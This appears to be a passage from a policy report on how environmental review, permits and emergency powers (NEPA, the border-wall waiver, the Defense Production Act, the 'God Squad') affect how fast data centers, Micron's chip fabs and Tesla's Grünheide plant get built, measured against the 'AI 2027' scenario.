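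The Board acted about five weeks after the environmental groups appealed, while at Southaven a federal court had still not ruled on the NAACP's request for an injunction after almost six months. Challengers can therefore sometimes stop a project faster through an agency's own appeals process than through a court, at least when the approval has an obvious gap. In *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026), Beatty Wozniak, a law firm that represents energy companies, advised developers and lenders to allow 12 to 24 months for an appeal when they plan financing and construction.

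### *Seven County* and the value of a short study

Townsite's opponents succeeded after NEPA challenges had become much harder to win. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal rail regulator had produced an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court threw out the regulator's approval, partly because the regulator hadn't fully studied the extra oil drilling at one end and the extra refining at the other.

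All eight justices who took part ruled against the appeals court, and four joined Justice Brett Kavanaugh's broader opinion. Judges must now give agencies substantial deference on how much detail a study needs and which effects it covers. An agency doesn't have to study the effects of separate projects, even if it can foresee those effects. If a study has a gap, a judge should not automatically cancel the approval, particularly when nothing suggests a fuller study would have changed the decision.

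For a data center on federal land, this narrows what opponents can argue. They may struggle to overturn an approval on the grounds that BLM's review left out a distant power plant that someone else would build to supply the grid. They can still object if BLM fails to study the site's own noise, water use or effect on wildlife.

The small counts by Carlton Fields and NAEP suggest that plaintiffs have won less often since the ruling. But *Seven County* mainly helps an agency that has studied the project under review. BLM had not studied the Townsite data center, so there was little judgment to defer to. If BLM had written even a fairly short assessment, the appellants would have had to show that it was unreasonable, which is now much harder. The ruling therefore makes a proper study more valuable to developers, because the resulting approval is more likely to survive a challenge.

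BLM took about seven months, counting from November 2025, to approve the amended application. Environmental assessments at the Department of Transportation averaged 9.6 months, though that figure is probably too low. At that pace, a new assessment begun in November would have been ready around the beginning of September 2026, when the Board issued its stay. Opponents could also have appealed an approval based on it, but their case would have been weaker.

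### What has happened since the stay

On September 21, BLM asked the Board to cancel its approval and return the application for more review. The company didn't object, but the city did, pointing out that BLM had not promised an environmental assessment, public involvement or a formal role for the city, and that granting the request would end the stay, according to KTNV's *Bureau of Land Management asks court to revisit Boulder City data center* (2026). The approval was gone by the end of October, before the Board had made a final ruling.

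On November 3, nearly 71 percent of Boulder City voters rejected a proposal to allow data centers on city-owned land in the Eldorado Valley (Heath 2026, *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?*). The vote ruled out the company's original site but did not bind BLM. In early December, the company told KTNV that BLM was analyzing the federal site further, with a required public comment period.

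More than five months after the first approval, the company still had no right to build a data center there. BLM had skipped a new environmental assessment and a comment period, which has so far saved no time. The company may still get its data center, because NEPA lets BLM approve the project after studying its effects. An anonymous BLM employee told KTNV that the renewed review was "lip service" and that approval was a foregone conclusion. If so, the opponents have won a delay and a chance to comment, though another appeal is possible if BLM approves the project again.

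Some members of Congress want to close the route that Townsite used. Titus has introduced a bill that would require a new environmental review before BLM changes an existing right-of-way to allow a data center. A separate bill would ban large AI data centers from federally managed land.

The zoning dispute remains open because the Board based its stay on NEPA and never decided whether the city's rules applied. Boulder City would probably struggle to enforce them against a federal right-of-way, but it could make the project harder in other ways. The company plans to get construction water from the city's wastewater plant, though it could buy water elsewhere within 50 miles. Nevada also has leverage through tax breaks. During the 2026 campaign, both major candidates for governor said data centers on federal land would lose those tax breaks if they didn't follow state rules on water and energy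 costs.

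## Factory approvals in New York, Idaho and Brandenburg

The robot economy in *AI 2027* needs chip, car and robot factories as well as data centers. Chip factories (fabs) need many approvals because they use a lot of water and many hazardous chemicals. Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, announced two fabs in the autumn of 2022, one on its headquarters campus in Boise, Idaho, and one on undeveloped land in Clay, New York. The federal environmental review was short for the Boise fab and long for the Clay fab. Micron expects its first chips from Boise in mid-2027 and from Clay in 2030. Tesla built most of its car factory at Grünheide, in the German state of Brandenburg, before it had the final permit.

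### Micron's two sites

| | Boise, first fab | Clay, first fab |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | September 2022 | October 2022 |
| Federal review | Environmental assessment, 2024 | Environmental impact statement, early 2024 to November 2025 |
| Federal approval to pay the subsidy | By summer 2025, when a payment arrived | December 16, 2025 |
| Construction began | October 2023 | January 2026 |
| Earlier target for first output | 2026 | 2028 |
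| Current target for first output | Mid-2027 | 2030 |

Both sites came under NEPA partly because of federal money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidizes American chip production. Area Development's *Micron Technology Establishes Boise, Idaho, Fab* (2022) reports that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, credited the act with making the Boise investment possible. The Commerce Department office that pays the subsidies had to study each plant's effects first. That requirement applied only to the payment, so Micron could start building at Boise with its own money. It did so about six months before it signed even preliminary terms for the subsidy.

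Micron couldn't do the same at Clay. The site has wetlands and streams, so the company needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and New York also requires a state environmental review. NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act* lists the documents behind the federal decision, including restoration plans for several creeks, a biological opinion on protected species and more than a dozen appendices on subjects from traffic to blasting. Micron held its groundbreaking a month after the decision.

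### How much of the gap the review explains

Clay's first chips should arrive two and a half to three and a half years after Boise's. Construction began 27 months later at Clay, so the review could have caused at most 27 months of the delay. The rest comes from Clay's longer building schedule. Micron allows about 45 months from the start of construction to the first finished wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) at Boise, and four to five years at Clay.

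By 2025, Micron was waiting for approvals. Mehrotra said in mid-2025 that ground preparation in New York would follow the environmental reviews, according to Tom's Hardware. Construction Dive's *Micron pours first concrete at $100B New York chip fab* (2026) reported that the contractor Gilbane was already doing preconstruction work in August. In September, Micron told investors it was still working with state and federal authorities.

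It's much less clear that Micron would have started in 2023 or 2024 if approval had been instant. It originally planned to begin construction at Clay in 2024. But memory prices collapsed, and in 2023 the company cut spending and pushed back production at both sites, according to AnandTech's *Micron*. In mid-2024 it still told investors it would time equipment purchases to match demand. The next year it decided to open a second Boise fab before its first in New York, because the two Idaho plants could share costs and sit beside its research center. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that it also moved some of its federal subsidy to that second fab. These are ordinary business reasons, though a long review in New York would also have made Idaho more attractive.

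The final impact statement moved the opening of Micron's factory in Clay from 2028 to 2030. Micron said it had updated the date based on how long other companies had taken to build fabs on undeveloped American land, according to Construction Dive. The company still needed the government's final decision at that point, which may have made it reluctant to blame the review for the delay.

The legal delay at Clay is therefore between a few weeks, measured against Micron's 2025 plan, and about two years, measured against its 2022 plan. Several months to a year seems most likely, since Micron was ready to prepare the ground in 2025 but was in no hurry before that.

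Site conditions account for some of the remaining gap. Particle.news' *Micron Sets Jan. 16 Groundbreaking for New York Megafab* describes a 1,400-acre site that needed a rail spur and about 9 million cubic yards of fill. Micron also had to clear hundreds of acres of trees by March 31, because protections for endangered bats ban cutting from April through October. If the federal decision had come three months later, the ban might have delayed the work by most of a year.

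Micron also broke ground on a new fab in Singapore in January 2026, the same month as at Clay, and expects the first wafers there in the second half of 2028. Clay will take at least a year longer after groundbreaking. The earlier review in New York cannot explain that difference, because both projects had already reached construction. The Singapore plant will make a different kind of memory and stands inside an existing Micron complex.

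Electricity seems to have affected Micron's choice of location more than its schedule. The head of the New York Power Authority said that cheap electricity was vital in attracting the company, and Micron has not blamed a power shortage for the delays at either site.

Demand for memory has become a reason to build factories quickly. AI data centers have created a worldwide memory shortage, and Micron's quarterly revenue rose by nearly 380 percent in a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). Micron poured the first concrete at Clay in July 2026, more than three months ahead of plan (Micron, 2026), though in May it had told the county legislature to expect the first wafer in 2030 (Micron, 2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that operations could begin as early as the first quarter of 2029, with substantial output the following year.

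Micron's Boise factory has also been delayed, despite its shorter review. In early 2026 a banner on the unfinished building still read "Coming 2026", according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S.'s biggest memory-chip maker, Boise's Micron, booms as never before*, but Micron no longer expected any output until 2027.

### The 2024 exemption for chip plants

Congress tried to remove the federal review for some subsidized fabs while Micron's was under way. President Biden signed the law, U.S. Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), on October 2, 2024. Under it, a CHIPS subsidy does not count as a major federal action, and so does not trigger NEPA, if the project meets any one of three conditions:

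- Work on the project began by the end of 2024.
- The government provides only a loan or a loan guarantee.
- Grants and other direct aid cover no more than 10 percent of the project's cost.

The law also exempts these subsidies from federal historic preservation review. But it removes only the reviews that the subsidy would trigger, so a wetlands permit can still trigger a NEPA review of a fab. It also leaves state and local permits in place. These make up most American environmental permits, and the EPA issues fewer than 5 percent, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*.

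The first condition mostly helped companies that were already building. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House of Representatives aims to streamline fab projects* gave Intel and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, as examples. It described the other two conditions as nearly impossible to meet because chipmakers need the money. This was probably too pessimistic about the 10 percent limit, because subsidies are often small compared with the cost of a fab. NIST puts Micron's final award at $6.44 billion, against planned spending of up to $150 billion over two decades. That is about 4 percent, although the share would be higher if officials counted only the first few fabs.

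Boise would have qualified under the first condition. Clay might have qualified under the third, but the government finished its full impact statement anyway, 13 months after the law took effect. It probably did so because Clay's wetlands permit would have required a NEPA review regardless.

None of the major chipmakers is known to have brought forward an opening date because of the exemption. Clay's opening date slipped by two years after the exemption passed. Intel delayed its Ohio plant, which had started construction in time to qualify, to around 2030 to save money and match demand. The law did reduce one risk. Without it, officials could have withheld subsidies while they finished more reviews, and a company that needed the money might have stopped building. But for a plant already under construction with private money, the exemption mainly affects when the subsidy arrives.

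Opponents made a similar point before the law passed. Congressman Frank Pallone argued that chip projects were on track and that the bill would weaken NEPA for no reason, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Senate passed the bill unanimously, but more than 100 House Democrats voted against it. Harry Manin of the Sierra Club told Bloomberg Law that communities near exempt plants might have to rely on the subsidy contracts for environmental commitments, which the contracts don't always include (*Semiconductor Plant Permit Carveouts Stoke Environmental Worries*, 2024).

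### How long fabs take in other countries

The idea that permits slow American fabs owes much to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. VerWey warned a year before the CHIPS Act that its subsidies could trigger NEPA. He used an industry database to find 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, then averaged the days from the start of construction to the start of production.

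| Region | Average construction time, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days |
| South Korea | 620 days |
| Taiwan | 654 days |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 days |
| China | 701 days |
| Americas | 736 days |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days |

The United States had also become slower at building fabs, with the average time to build one rising from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s. The number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22 between those decades. China built 95 fabs in the 2010s, in an average of 675 days.

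VerWey measured from the start of construction, so these figures leave out any earlier wait for approval, although they are often taken as a measure of permitting. Some permits do cause problems during construction, and VerWey argues that regulation partly explains the figures. But the data cannot separate its effect from those of the fabs' size and complexity, labor costs, or the loss of experienced builders in a country that was building fewer fabs. The study also leaves out expansions of existing fabs, which companies such as Samsung and TSMC often prefer.

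American fabs still take twice as long to build as Taiwanese ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Micron's Boise fab will need roughly 1,350 days from the start of construction to the first wafers, far more than the American average in the 2010s. The federal review did not delay the start of construction.

### Tesla's early start at Grünheide

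Tesla announced its factory near Berlin in November 2019 and applied for the main environmental permit the next month. The company planned to open the factory in July 2021. German pollution law lets a builder start before the permit arrives if the authority expects to grant it. The builder must promise to pay for any damage and to restore the land if the authority refuses the permit.

Brandenburg's environmental agency gave Tesla 19 of these preliminary approvals, for stages such as clearing forest, laying foundations and installing machines. They can also cover equipment tests, so they go well beyond the early construction that the EPA proposed allowing in 2026. The state required Tesla to provide €100 million in security in case it had to remove what it had built.

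Environmental groups could still challenge each stage in court. In February 2020 a court stopped Tesla from clearing trees, then let it resume within a week. In December 2020 judges halted clearing again because lizards and snakes were hibernating in the forest, and a higher court later protected only part of the area. These halts delayed the clearing by days or weeks.

Tesla's changes to its own plans probably caused more delay. The company revised its application in 2020, and in 2021 it added a battery factory, which required another round of public consultation. In April 2021 it complained in a letter to a court that it still had no final permit 16 months after applying. The state granted the permit on March 4, 2022, and the factory opened 18 days later, about eight months late.

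The preliminary approvals saved far more time than that. Tesla began clearing the site in February 2020 and had a nearly complete factory by late 2021, when Musk hoped to deliver the first cars. If Tesla had waited for the final permit and then built at the same speed, the factory would have opened around the start of 2024, almost two years later than it did. That may overstate the saving, because a company that couldn't build yet might have settled its plans earlier and received the permit sooner. If Tesla had received the final permit instantly, the factory might have opened only a few months earlier than it did.

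Tesla accepted the risk of having to demolish the factory, but the arrangement also put pressure on the state, because by 2022 refusing the permit would have meant removing a finished plant that was about to employ thousands of people. The review could still change the permit's conditions, but it was unlikely to stop the project.

Tesla's later expansion met more resistance. The company wanted to double its capacity to a million cars a year and clear more forest next to the factory for a freight yard and storage. In February 2024, more than 60 percent of voters in a local poll opposed the plan for the additional land. Protesters moved into tree houses in the forest, and in March arsonists attacked a power pylon, which stopped production for about a week. The poll wasn't binding, and in May the municipal council approved a smaller version that spared roughly half of the trees. Later that year,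 the state approved a first stage of expansion inside the existing site. Tesla's European sales then fell sharply in 2025, so it had less reason to build the approved expansion.

### Building many factories in succession

A firm that builds one factory after another doesn't have to wait through the full approval process before starting each one. It can seek approval for the next site while it builds the current one, or for several factories at once. Micron took the second approach at Clay, where the environmental impact statement covers four fabs with a schedule that runs to 2041. If the plans stay close to what the government studied, the later fabs shouldn't need another statement of the same size.

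Applying early becomes harder as growth speeds up. If a firm doubles its rate of construction every year and review takes two years, it must apply now for four times as many factories as it is starting to build. If the rate doubled every six months, it would have to apply for 16 times as many. At that speed, the firm would have to choose sites and designs for an industry many times its present size, and neighbors and officials would have to judge all those plans at once.

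The designs would also keep changing. Tesla's changes at Grünheide led to new consultations during construction, and an AI that improved its factory designs every few weeks would constantly run into the same problem. A permit that caps total pollution and lets the company choose its equipment would work better. VerWey describes one that let Intel make 150 to 200 changes at its fab in Aloha, Oregon, without seeking a new air permit each time, which saved it "hundreds of business days". Such a permit would probably meet less opposition than a waiver because the pollution limit stays in force.

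Expanding an existing site is often the easiest option. The 2024 chip law includes a categorical exclusion for subsidized fabs on or next to a site where the company has already done similar building, if the new fab no more than doubles the developed area or supporting infrastructure. In principle, a company could use the exclusion repeatedly, going from one fab to two, then four. But each doubling needs more land, water and power from the same area, and Grünheide's residents accepted the first factory more readily than the second stage.

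Micron also waited for memory prices to recover, and Tesla held back because it had fewer European buyers. In the forecasts, money and demand are practically unlimited, so legal delay would make up a larger share of the wait than it did for these factories. At today's building speeds, construction would still take longer than the legal delay. Instant approvals for Clay might have saved Micron up to two years, but it would still have needed at least four more to build the fab and produce its first wafer.

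## Emergency powers, from the border wall to the 2025 energy emergency

Congress has given federal officials a few emergency powers that go much further than the faster reviews available to Micron. The strongest lets one cabinet secretary waive almost any law to build barriers on the Mexican border. That power is the closest real example of what *AI 2027* describes as "red tape is waived". Other powers cover energy projects, defense production and endangered species.

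### How the border waiver works

Section 102 of a 1996 immigration law requires the government to build barriers and roads near the border in areas of "high illegal entry". At first the government could waive only NEPA and the Endangered Species Act for this work. In 2005 Congress let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive "all legal requirements" where the secretary, at his or her sole discretion, considers it necessary. A waiver takes effect as soon as the secretary publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Barriers Along the U.S. Border* (2023).

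In July 2026, a single notice from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin waived dozens of laws along the Rio Grande from the Big Bend region of Texas to Lake Amistad, including NEPA, the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Wilderness Act. Texas Public Radio's *DHS waives environmental laws for border barriers and roads from Big Bend* (2026) reported that the notice didn't specify what the government would build where. Waivers typically also cover state and local rules on the same subjects as the listed federal laws, so a state cannot require its own air or wetlands permit. In the Rio Grande Valley, the department has even waived federal contracting laws, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS waives statutory requirements to expedite border wall projects*.

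Opponents can challenge a waiver only in federal district court, and only by claiming that it violates the Constitution. If they lose, they cannot go to an appeals court and can only ask the Supreme Court to take the case. By October 2023, secretaries had used the power more than 30 times. Plaintiffs had argued that Congress gave away its power to make laws, that a secretary was in effect repealing statutes, and that the waivers intruded on the states, but they had lost every case.

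One challenge succeeded briefly in 2026. On October 2, US District Judge Kathleen Cardone stopped construction throughout the Big Bend sector, which covers more than 500 miles of the border. The plaintiffs, who included a river guide and an environmental group, said the sector was not an area of high illegal entry. It accounts for over a quarter of the border but no more than 2.2 percent of yearly apprehensions, according to court filings cited in CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to resume border wall construction*. The government pointed to more than 89,000 apprehensions there over five years.

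The plaintiffs tried to get around the limit on lawsuits by invoking the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorize an agency's most significant actions. Cardone accepted this as a constitutional claim. The Supreme Court disagreed on November 9 and let construction resume while the government seeks a full review. Fox 26 Houston's *Supreme Court allows Big Bend border wall construction to proceed, pauses injunction* explains that the Court saw the claim as an argument that the secretary had exceeded his powers under the statute, which is a kind of claim Congress had barred. If the reasoning holds, a secretary could interpret "high illegal entry" very broadly before a court could step in.

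Cardone's order lasted 38 days. A border official put the cost at nearly $500,000 a day, or up to $19 million in total. Public anger also interrupted the work. In August, Republican and Democratic politicians, ranchers and local police objected after photographs showed bulldozers arriving at Big Bend National Park. Rodney Scott, the commissioner of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), paused construction inside the park until the end of September, although no court had ordered him to.

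### How much wall the government built

The government has built under the broad waiver for about two decades, with long interruptions.

| Period | What the government built |
|---|---|
| 2005–2011 | Several hundred miles of barriers |
| 2012–2016 | Very little |
| 2017–January 2021 | 458 miles of wall panels, but only 69 miles of completed wall system |
| 2021–2024 | Little new wall, with a waiver for 20 miles in 2023 |
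| January 2025–mid-June 2026 | 74 miles of primary wall |

The figures for President Trump's first term come from the Congressional Research Service. A completed wall system includes roads, lights and cameras as well as the panels. Many of the panels replaced older barriers, according to a CBP status paper (2021), so the length of border with a barrier grew by much less than 458 miles.

Over the four years of that term, the government installed about 2.2 miles of panels a week. The pace was only slightly faster for most of 2026, at about 2.6 miles of primary wall a week, according to Axios' *The clock is ticking on Trump's border wall* (2026). At that rate, the roughly 698 miles remaining would take another five years. Mullin wanted to finish within a year, which would take more than 13 miles a week. Scott put the current pace at 6 miles a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump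 administration's $46 billion 'smart wall' races ahead on the U.S.-Mexico border* (2026). That is close to the fastest stretch Axios found, 4 miles in five days in June.

### What still slowed the wall

**Money** set the pace for much of the time. Section 102 authorizes construction but does not pay for it. In his first term, Trump took almost $10 billion from military budgets to build more than Congress had funded. In 2025 Congress provided $46.5 billion, which remains available until September 2029, according to Greene (2026), in *What's the Status of Trump's Border Wall?*

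Even with the money and the waiver, the department had to design the wall and hire builders. It announced the first 11 contracts under the new funding in October and December 2025, PolitiFact found, three to five months after Congress approved the money. In late January 2026, an internal memo listed 102 miles of steel wall and 93 miles of floating barriers still waiting for the signature of Kristi Noem, then the secretary. If the memo was right, Noem was causing a delay even though she had the power to waive every law. The Independent's *The biggest obstacle to building more of Trump's border wall?* reported that she personally reviewed every contract over $100,000. Her department denied that she was holding up the wall.

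**Land** was a harder problem. GAO's *Southwest Border* (2020), an audit for Congress, reported that during Trump's first term the government was trying to acquire about 5,275 acres of private land, mostly in south Texas. Old property records and complicated negotiations slowed the work. Border officials told the auditors that acquiring private land could take years, and GAO found that the government could start sooner by building on federal land. Reason's *Texas Landowners Face a Difficult Decision* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the government sued the Catholic Diocese of Las Cruces for land at the foot of Mount Cristo Rey, a pilgrimage site in New Mexico.

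Even a waiver of "all legal requirements" can't entirely remove the delay involved in taking private land, because the Constitution requires the government to pay the owners. The government can sometimes take possession before a court decides the price, but it still has to identify the owners and file the case.

The government plans no wall on about 535 miles of the border because the terrain there is too rugged to cross easily. It will use sensors and towers instead.

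Policy also changed with the presidency. President Biden stopped most construction in 2021 and canceled contracts, but the waivers largely remained in force. In 2023 his homeland security secretary waived 26 federal laws for 20 miles of wall, because Congress had set aside money in 2019 that the government could spend only on fencing. The department signed the contract two days before the money expired.

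The border wall is an imperfect guide to building a factory. The wall crosses many properties, while a factory needs one site and perhaps a route for power lines and pipes, so land should be less of an obstacle. But a factory needs equipment that a steel fence doesn't, such as gas turbines or chipmaking machines. The wall does show that construction doesn't start immediately after a waiver. The first Big Bend waiver came in February 2026, and crews began a 47-mile section in the region in September.

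### The national energy emergency

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump declared a national energy emergency. Such a declaration lets officials use emergency powers that Congress has already written into other laws, but it does not suspend any law. Christine Wallace, an executive at the nuclear technology company Everstar, lists some of these powers in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* (2025): emergency wetlands permits from the Army Corps of Engineers, emergency consultations on endangered species and shorter NEPA reviews. The declaration covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower, geothermal energy and critical minerals, but excludes solar and wind.

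Wallace writes that the emergency has no natural time limit. By law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed some for decades.

In April 2025 the Interior Department used the energy emergency declaration to shorten its environmental reviews. It aimed to finish an environmental assessment in about 14 days and an environmental impact statement in about 28, while the ordinary legal limits are one and two years. Developers had to ask for the faster process, which covered only energy and mineral projects that needed Interior's approval, mostly on federal land.

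The first project to use it was Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah owned by the Canadian company Anfield. The department announced a 14-day review on May 12, 2025, and approved the mine 11 days later. It was an easy case, because Anfield planned to reopen an old underground mine and disturb only about three acres of new ground. The company broke ground in November.

If an environmental assessment had taken 9.6 months, the Department of Transportation's average, it would have ended around the end of February 2026. If Anfield had made all its other preparations during the review, it could have broken ground then, so the emergency process saved about four months. If it needed the approval before it could prepare anything, the process saved about nine months. When Anfield could sell uranium also depended on the mill where it planned to process the ore, which had been idle since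 the 1980s and needed Utah's approval to restart. The emergency did not speed up that approval.

Interior also offered the short reviews to three geothermal exploration projects in Nevada. Exploration involves drilling to learn whether a site has enough heat, so an approval can come years before a power plant is built.

Wallace also cites as progress the government's selection of 11 reactor projects for a pilot program and the accelerated restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island. These are weak evidence that the emergency declaration worked. The pilot program came from a separate executive order in May 2025, and selecting a project is only an early step toward an operating reactor. She also doesn't estimate when any of the projects would have been ready without the declaration.

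In May 2025, fifteen states sued over the declaration. They argued that the country was producing record amounts of energy, so there was no real emergency, and that agencies could use their emergency procedures only for events such as disasters. Judges are usually reluctant to second-guess a president's emergency declaration, but they may be more willing to ask whether a particular agency's rules allow emergency procedures for a mine or pipeline that isn't urgently needed.

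A 14-day review at least produces a study of the actual project, unlike the shortcut at the Townsite data center, and *Seven County* makes such a study harder to challenge.

The energy secretary has another emergency power, which does not depend on the president's declaration. Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the secretary can order a power plant to run or to be connected temporarily to the grid. A company that must break an environmental law to comply is not liable, even under state law. Such an order lasts up to 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. In 2025 the Energy Department used Section 202(c) to keep a coal plant in Michigan open past its planned retirement. Wallace wants the department to use it to connect new reactors too. Section 202(c) could help a factory get electricity from an existing plant, but it does not authorize anyone to build the factory.

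### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which the president invokes in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, provides two main tools. Presidents delegate both to cabinet secretaries:

- **Priority orders.** The government can require a supplier to fill one order before others. It could make a turbine manufacturer serve a factory that the government considers vital to national defense before a data center that ordered years earlier.
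- **Finance.** The government can make or guarantee loans, and commit to buying a product, so that a supplier has a reason to expand.

These tools can address equipment shortages, which a permit waiver cannot. Large gas turbines now take more than five years to arrive, so moving to the front of the queue could save a favored developer more time than any waiver. But a priority order does not produce an extra turbine, and customers who lose their place wait longer. Government finance can increase the total supply, but only after manufacturers have built new capacity.

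A newer question is whether the act can also override permits. The main test is a California oil pipeline that spilled 142,000 gallons near Santa Barbara in 2015 and then stood idle. Sable Offshore, a Texas company, wanted to restart it, but in October 2025 the State Fire Marshal refused because Sable had not completed the required repairs. In March 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the act to order the company to start pumping.

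The Justice Department had prepared the legal argument in a 22-page opinion the same month. According to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump Poised to Preempt State Authority* (2026), the opinion's main claims are that a cabinet secretary can act without the president, that no emergency has to exist yet, and that an order under the act overrides any conflicting state law. The department accepted Sable's account of its dispute with California without checking it.

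The argument is clearest when federal and state orders conflict directly. If the federal government orders a company to pump oil and California forbids it, the company can't obey both, and federal law normally prevails. The act also protects companies from penalties for complying with an order. But Congress may not have authorized that sort of order. Linda Krop, chief counsel of the Santa Barbara-based Environmental Defense Center, argues that Sable had no defense contracts and wasn't producing anything, so the government had nothing to prioritize (Fernandez 2026, *Trump expands federal power over energy production as Sable pipeline fight continues*).

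Two judges have disagreed on whether the federal order overrides state law. In April 2026 a state judge, Donna Geck, kept in place an injunction that barred Sable from restarting until it complied with state and local rules. She found that nothing in the act lets a company under a federal order break other laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California judge rebukes Trump-backed plan that bypasses state authority* (2026). In August a federal judge, Stephen Wilson, ruled that the order overrides any state law that conflicts with Sable's ability to run the pipeline. An appeal is likely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge allows controversial oil company to continue pumping, strips California of oversight* (2026).

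Even Wilson kept the safety conditions that Sable had to meet under a 2020 court settlement, though he moved their enforcement from the Fire Marshal to a federal pipeline agency. He also fined Sable almost $1.5 million for violating the settlement. California's parks department had refused to let the company use four miles of a state park for repairs, and Wilson held that the department had no right to refuse, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore* (2026).

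The case is a strong precedent for restarting an existing facility but a weaker one for building a new factory, because the government would have to argue that an order to produce robots implies permission to build the plant. Law360's *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* predicts that Wilson's ruling will encourage more federal attempts to override states but won't settle whether those attempts are legal.

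Fernandez notes that in September 2026 Trump added the interior secretary to the officials who can use the act for energy projects. Trump's order does not itself grant permits or override state law.

### Exemptions from the Endangered Species Act

In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it would have wiped out the snail darter, a small fish. Within months, Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, often called the "God Squad", which can exempt a federal action from the Endangered Species Act. Six senior federal officials sit on it, along with a representative of any state involved.

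There are two ways to get an exemption. An agency, a governor or a company seeking a federal permit can apply once the government's wildlife services have found that a project would threaten a species' survival, but that process is long and detailed. The second way is much faster, because the committee must grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security.

Before March 2026, the Endangered Species Committee had met only three times, and nobody had sought an exemption on national security grounds, according to WTOP News' *Judge won't block meeting that could exempt Gulf drilling* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then asked for an exemption for all federally overseen oil and gas work in the Gulf of Mexico, where about 50 Rice's whales remain. The Interior Department announced a committee meeting on March 16. The committee voted unanimously for the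 exemption on March 31, according to Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption*.

The exemption also ended a lawsuit in which environmental groups had been challenging the wildlife study behind the drilling since May 2025. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because the study no longer mattered, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision*. Another court later dismissed three lawsuits against the exemption itself because only appeals courts may review such exemptions.

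By December, the environmental groups had withdrawn their petitions in the appeals court, though they could still appeal the dismissals. The remaining challenge there comes from the oil industry, which disputes whether the committee can make an exemption conditional on measures to limit the damage. The court will hear arguments in January 2027, according to the law firm Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026).

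Hegseth's request succeeded in about two weeks, and eight months later no court had stopped the exemption. A similar exemption would do little for a robot factory on private farmland that needs no federal approval or money. It would help if the factory needed a wetlands permit and a protected species lived on the site.

### Building in the Second World War

The wartime conversion that *AI 2027* uses as a comparison took place before any of these environmental laws existed. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941 and completed its first bomber there in the second half of 1942. Even without environmental review, the plant did not reach full speed, about one bomber an hour, until 1944, partly because Ford lacked workers and housing and the military kept changing the design.

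The government also had stronger powers over land. For the nuclear works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, it took around 59,000 acres and gave some families only a few weeks to leave. But wartime officials added some approval requirements even as they removed others. In April 1942 the War Production Board banned most nonessential construction without its permission, to save steel and other materials for the war. A government that treated robot factories as a wartime priority might restrict other construction in the same way.

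### Which powers could cover a robot factory

| Power | Who can use it | What it covers | How long it lasts | Overrides state law? | Private robot factory today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border waiver | Homeland Security secretary | Barriers and roads near the border | Until a secretary withdraws it | Yes | No |
| Energy emergency | President, then federal agencies | Federal approvals for most energy except solar and wind | One year, renewable | No | Only its energy supply |
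| Federal Power Act, Section 202(c) | Energy secretary | Running or temporarily connecting power plants | Up to 90 days if it conflicts with environmental law, renewable | Yes | Only its electricity |
| Defense Production Act | President and cabinet secretaries | Supply contracts, materials and finance | While Congress keeps renewing the act | Disputed | Yes for equipment and money, uncertain for permits |
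| Endangered Species Act exemption | Committee, which must agree if the defense secretary finds a security need | Species protections for federal actions | Usually permanent | No | Only if it needs federal approval or funding |

None of these powers would clearly let a company build a robot factory without the usual permits. The Defense Production Act comes closest, and the government could use it now to get turbines and machine tools to the factory sooner. The company would still need zoning approval and any required state air permit, unless higher courts accept Wilson's reading and extend it to new construction.

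Congress would have to pass a new law to allow a waiver as broad as the border wall's. It could copy Section 102 almost word for word, naming an official, defining the factories and areas covered, allowing that official to waive all legal requirements, and limiting lawsuits to constitutional claims. The courts' record on the wall suggests that such a law would probably survive legal challenges. However, Congress granted the wall waiver for a government project on a national border. Supporters of a factory law would also have to persuade members to give up their own constituents' right to object to a private company's plant nearby.

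## Special economic zones for AI

Special economic zones are far more common than waivers as broad as the border wall's. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, counted nearly 5,400 zones across 147 economies in 2019. Many offer lower taxes but don't change the rules for building permits, so they have little in common with the zones in *AI 2027*.

### Three kinds of zone

Some zones change only taxes and customs. Congress authorized foreign-trade zones in 1934. A factory in one can import parts without paying duty until the finished product enters the American market. This may save the company a lot of money, but the factory needs the same building and air permits as one outside the zone.

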